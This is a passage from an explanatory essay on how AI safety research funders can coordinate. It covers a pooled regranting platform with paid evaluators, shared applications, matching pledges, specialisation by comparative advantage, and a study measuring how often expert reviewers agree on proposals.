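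This is the agreement that foundations A and B needed in the waiting game. Funders no longer have to haggle over who pays, though one can still avoid paying for a project by leaving it off its list. By default, everyone on the platform can see an evaluator's list, so others can notice a surprising omission. Funders also have to approve the final allocation and send the money within two months, or Habryka will exclude them from later rounds.

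The funders tentatively listed for the first round usually give separately. Tallinn offered $10 million if others provided another $10 million. Dustin Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million, two anonymous donors at least $5 million between them, and the Long-Term Future Fund and a related fund about $2 million each. Including two small donors, the others' planned contributions totaled about $14 million, enough to meet Tallinn's condition if they all kept to their plans.

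Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, so one who directs $2 million earns $40,000. The fee pays experts for work they would otherwise have to do as a favour, but it rewards them for being popular with donors rather than for judging grants well. Several evaluators do have reputations to lose, which gives them some reason to choose carefully. Holding back half the fee until someone had checked how the grants turned out would help, though good grants can take years to show results.

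Applicants don't need to write a new proposal for every donor. Lightcone Commons imported recent applications from the Long-Term Future Fund and two other platforms. A single application through its *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* enters both a specialised fund and the general round. A project that can't wait three months may get an immediate grant from someone a funder has given a budget. If evaluators recommend the project, the next round repays that budget.

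### Sharing applications and rejections

A shared database of grants would help even funders who don't want to make decisions jointly. For each grant, it would need to record who first supplied the money, who passed it on, what it was for, and how much the recipient had actually received. Analysts could then avoid counting regranted money twice, and a funder considering a new test for bioweapons risks could find out who was already writing one. Secret work could be listed with only a subject and a contact.

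Sharing applications is more useful than sharing lists of grants, because applications also show what nobody has funded. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* makes each application visible by default to the funders, evaluators and grantors on the platform, which is close to a shared database for one part of philanthropy. Government agencies would find this harder, since they usually promise applicants confidentiality. They could let applicants agree, by ticking a box on the form, to share their proposal with named funders.

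The Alignment Project shows how useful such a box might be. AISI turned down 41 of its shortlisted proposals, which its staff had already helped to improve. At the average grant of £450,000, funding all 41 would have cost about £18 million (roughly $25 million), or about 2.5% of what Coefficient expects to commit this year. Not all of them would deserve the money, but Coefficient regards staff time as its main constraint, and its staff could read 41 finished proposals much faster than they could find 41 new teams.

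A second funder that learns AISI rejected a project may assume AISI had a good reason and not look closely. AISI could reduce this risk by sharing the project's scores and reviewers' comments, so that the next funder can see whether the objection was to the science, the budget or the fit with AISI's remit.

### Matching

A funder can also keep others from waiting for it to pay by making its money conditional. If foundation A offers $1 million on the condition that foundation B gives the other $1 million, B can pay and get $2 million of work funded, or refuse and get nothing. B should pay if it believes A would otherwise withhold its money. Tallinn's offer to Lightcone Commons applied the same logic to a whole fund.

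The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses matching pledges for individual grants. Its donor commits to add, for example, 50 cents or $3 for every outside dollar an organisation raises, up to a limit. In 2025 these pledges made up $9.7 million, or 28%, of the funding SFF recommended. SFF wants them to make organisations less dependent on a single funder, and its algorithm favoured applicants who accepted them. The *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* continued the scheme.

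Matching works only if the donor would withhold the money when others don't give. Otherwise, the match misleads other donors about how much good their gifts do. But when the condition is real, a good research group can lose money because its staff are bad at fundraising. This risk is especially high for theoretical work, which is harder to explain to the public than a dramatic demonstration. Habryka has chosen to give matching no special treatment and leaves evaluators to decide whether it makes a particular grant more cost-effective.

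### Dividing the work

Funders could also specialise according to comparative advantage, which depends on what each gives up by doing a task, not on who does it best. Suppose that with £1 million a government institute could run ten model tests or supervise five theory projects, while a foundation could run two tests or supervise four theory projects. The institute is better at both, but it gives up half a theory project for each test it runs, while the foundation gives up two.

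If the foundation and the institute each split their money evenly between tests and theory, together they fund six tests and four and a half theory projects. If the foundation funds only theory and the institute spends 90% of its money on tests, they fund nine tests and the same amount of theory.

OpenAI used this argument to explain its gift to the Alignment Project, which funds independent research while OpenAI's staff do the research that needs the strongest models. OpenAI also wants outside work to be "uncorrelated" with its own, in case today's main methods stop working. This is a sound reason to fund outsiders, but it doesn't cover research on OpenAI's own products for which outsiders need both access and money.

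Specialisation can also leave gaps. If the foundation leaves all testing to the institute and ministers then cut the institute's budget, nobody may be ready to take over. AISI's change of plan over the second round is a mild example of how quickly a partner's intentions can change. A funder that relies on another to cover a subject should check every year that the other funder still covers it.

### Common research agendas

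The Singapore Consensus is a shared list of research problems. It gives funders common terms and helps a small agency without AI specialists write a sensible call for proposals. But it doesn't commit anyone to fund anything, and ten funders could all pick the same fashionable item and leave the rest unfunded. The list would coordinate spending much better if each funder marked the items it planned to support over the next year and roughly how much it would spend.

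Government institutes have gone slightly further. Ten governments, counting the European Union as one, founded an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. At its first meeting, members and a foundation announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content, though each runs its own programme. Members have since tested the same models together and compared their methods, including in languages that American or British testers might neglect. Joint testing suits cooperation because institutes can share the cost of developing a test and still draw their own conclusions. Research that touches on national security or commercial advantage is harder to share, and by late 2025 the American centre's mandate included resisting foreign regulation as well as cooperating with foreign institutes.

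### Does coordination spread mistakes?

If a whole field relies on one selection process, no other funder can catch the good proposals it misses. Suppose any given funder has a 40% chance of wrongly rejecting an excellent but odd proposal. If three funders decide independently, the chance that all of them reject it is 0.4³, or about 6%. If they defer to a single panel whose judgment is no better than each of theirs, the chance is 40%.

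Having several independent funders is a disadvantage when a proposal would do harm, such as one to publish a detailed method for getting round the safeguards on biological knowledge. If three funders decide independently and each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it, the chance that at least one does is 27%, compared with 10% for the single panel. In Lightcone Commons, nobody can veto another funder's grant, which helps it find neglected ideas but makes it badly suited to stopping dangerous ones. Most poor safety research only wastes money, so independent decisions are the better default. For the few projects that could help an attacker, funders should agree to consult one another before anyone pays.

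How much this matters depends on how often competent reviewers disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured such disagreement in AI safety. A model wrote research proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of someone from the other pair.

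| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Before discussion | 53% |
| After discussion, when the researcher felt strongly confident | 68% |
| As above, with a gap of at least two points between the proposals | 77% |

Before they talked, experts agreed about which of two proposals was better barely more often than the 50% expected by chance. The increase to 68% is encouraging because researchers were compared with people who had not taken part in the same conversation, so it can't simply reflect one colleague persuading another. But some of the increase comes from excluding judgements that researchers felt unsure about. The disagreements had serious causes, such as different views on whether a technique would work, and trivial ones, such as misreading the proposal.

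These figures give a rough estimate of how reliable one reviewer is. If one proposal in each pair really is better, and each reviewer independently picks it with probability q, two reviewers agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 53% implies that a reviewer is right about 62% of the time, and agreement of 68% implies 80%. A majority of three reviewers who are each right 62% of the time would be right about 68% of the time, so adding reviewers helps less than having the first ones discuss their reasons.

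*TASTE* probably understates how well a good panel can judge proposals. A reader on LessWrong estimated that the researchers had only about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion. The researchers also knew nothing about the people who would do the work, while AISI's reviewers could consider a team's record. But in the first week of the Alignment Project's review, each of 800 outlines may have had less than ten minutes, and that stage eliminated most applicants.

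Joint funding can also spread a partner's interests, as well as its mistakes. Bak-Coleman, a critic of the government's wider plans for science, argues that the topics of a 2026 programme called Moonshots lean towards what the technology industry wants. NSF is contributing $17.25 million to the programme alongside money from the industry. A committee gives eight teams $250,000 each, and after six months they compete for a $10 million grant. The programme isn't specifically about AI safety, but the same risk exists wherever a company helps to choose the topics. OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project carried little of this risk because it arrived after the topics and reviewers were in place.

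Funders could get much of the benefit of coordination by sharing applications early but keeping their assessments private until each has scored the proposal, as the researchers did in *TASTE*. They could then compare assessments and split the funding. They could also test whether their reviewers' scores predict the quality of the research. A joint fund could take the 40 proposals nearest to its cut-off, fund 20 of them at random, and check after two years whether the higher-scoring projects among them had produced better research. If they hadn't, the fund could spend less time ranking proposals of that quality and answer applicants sooner.
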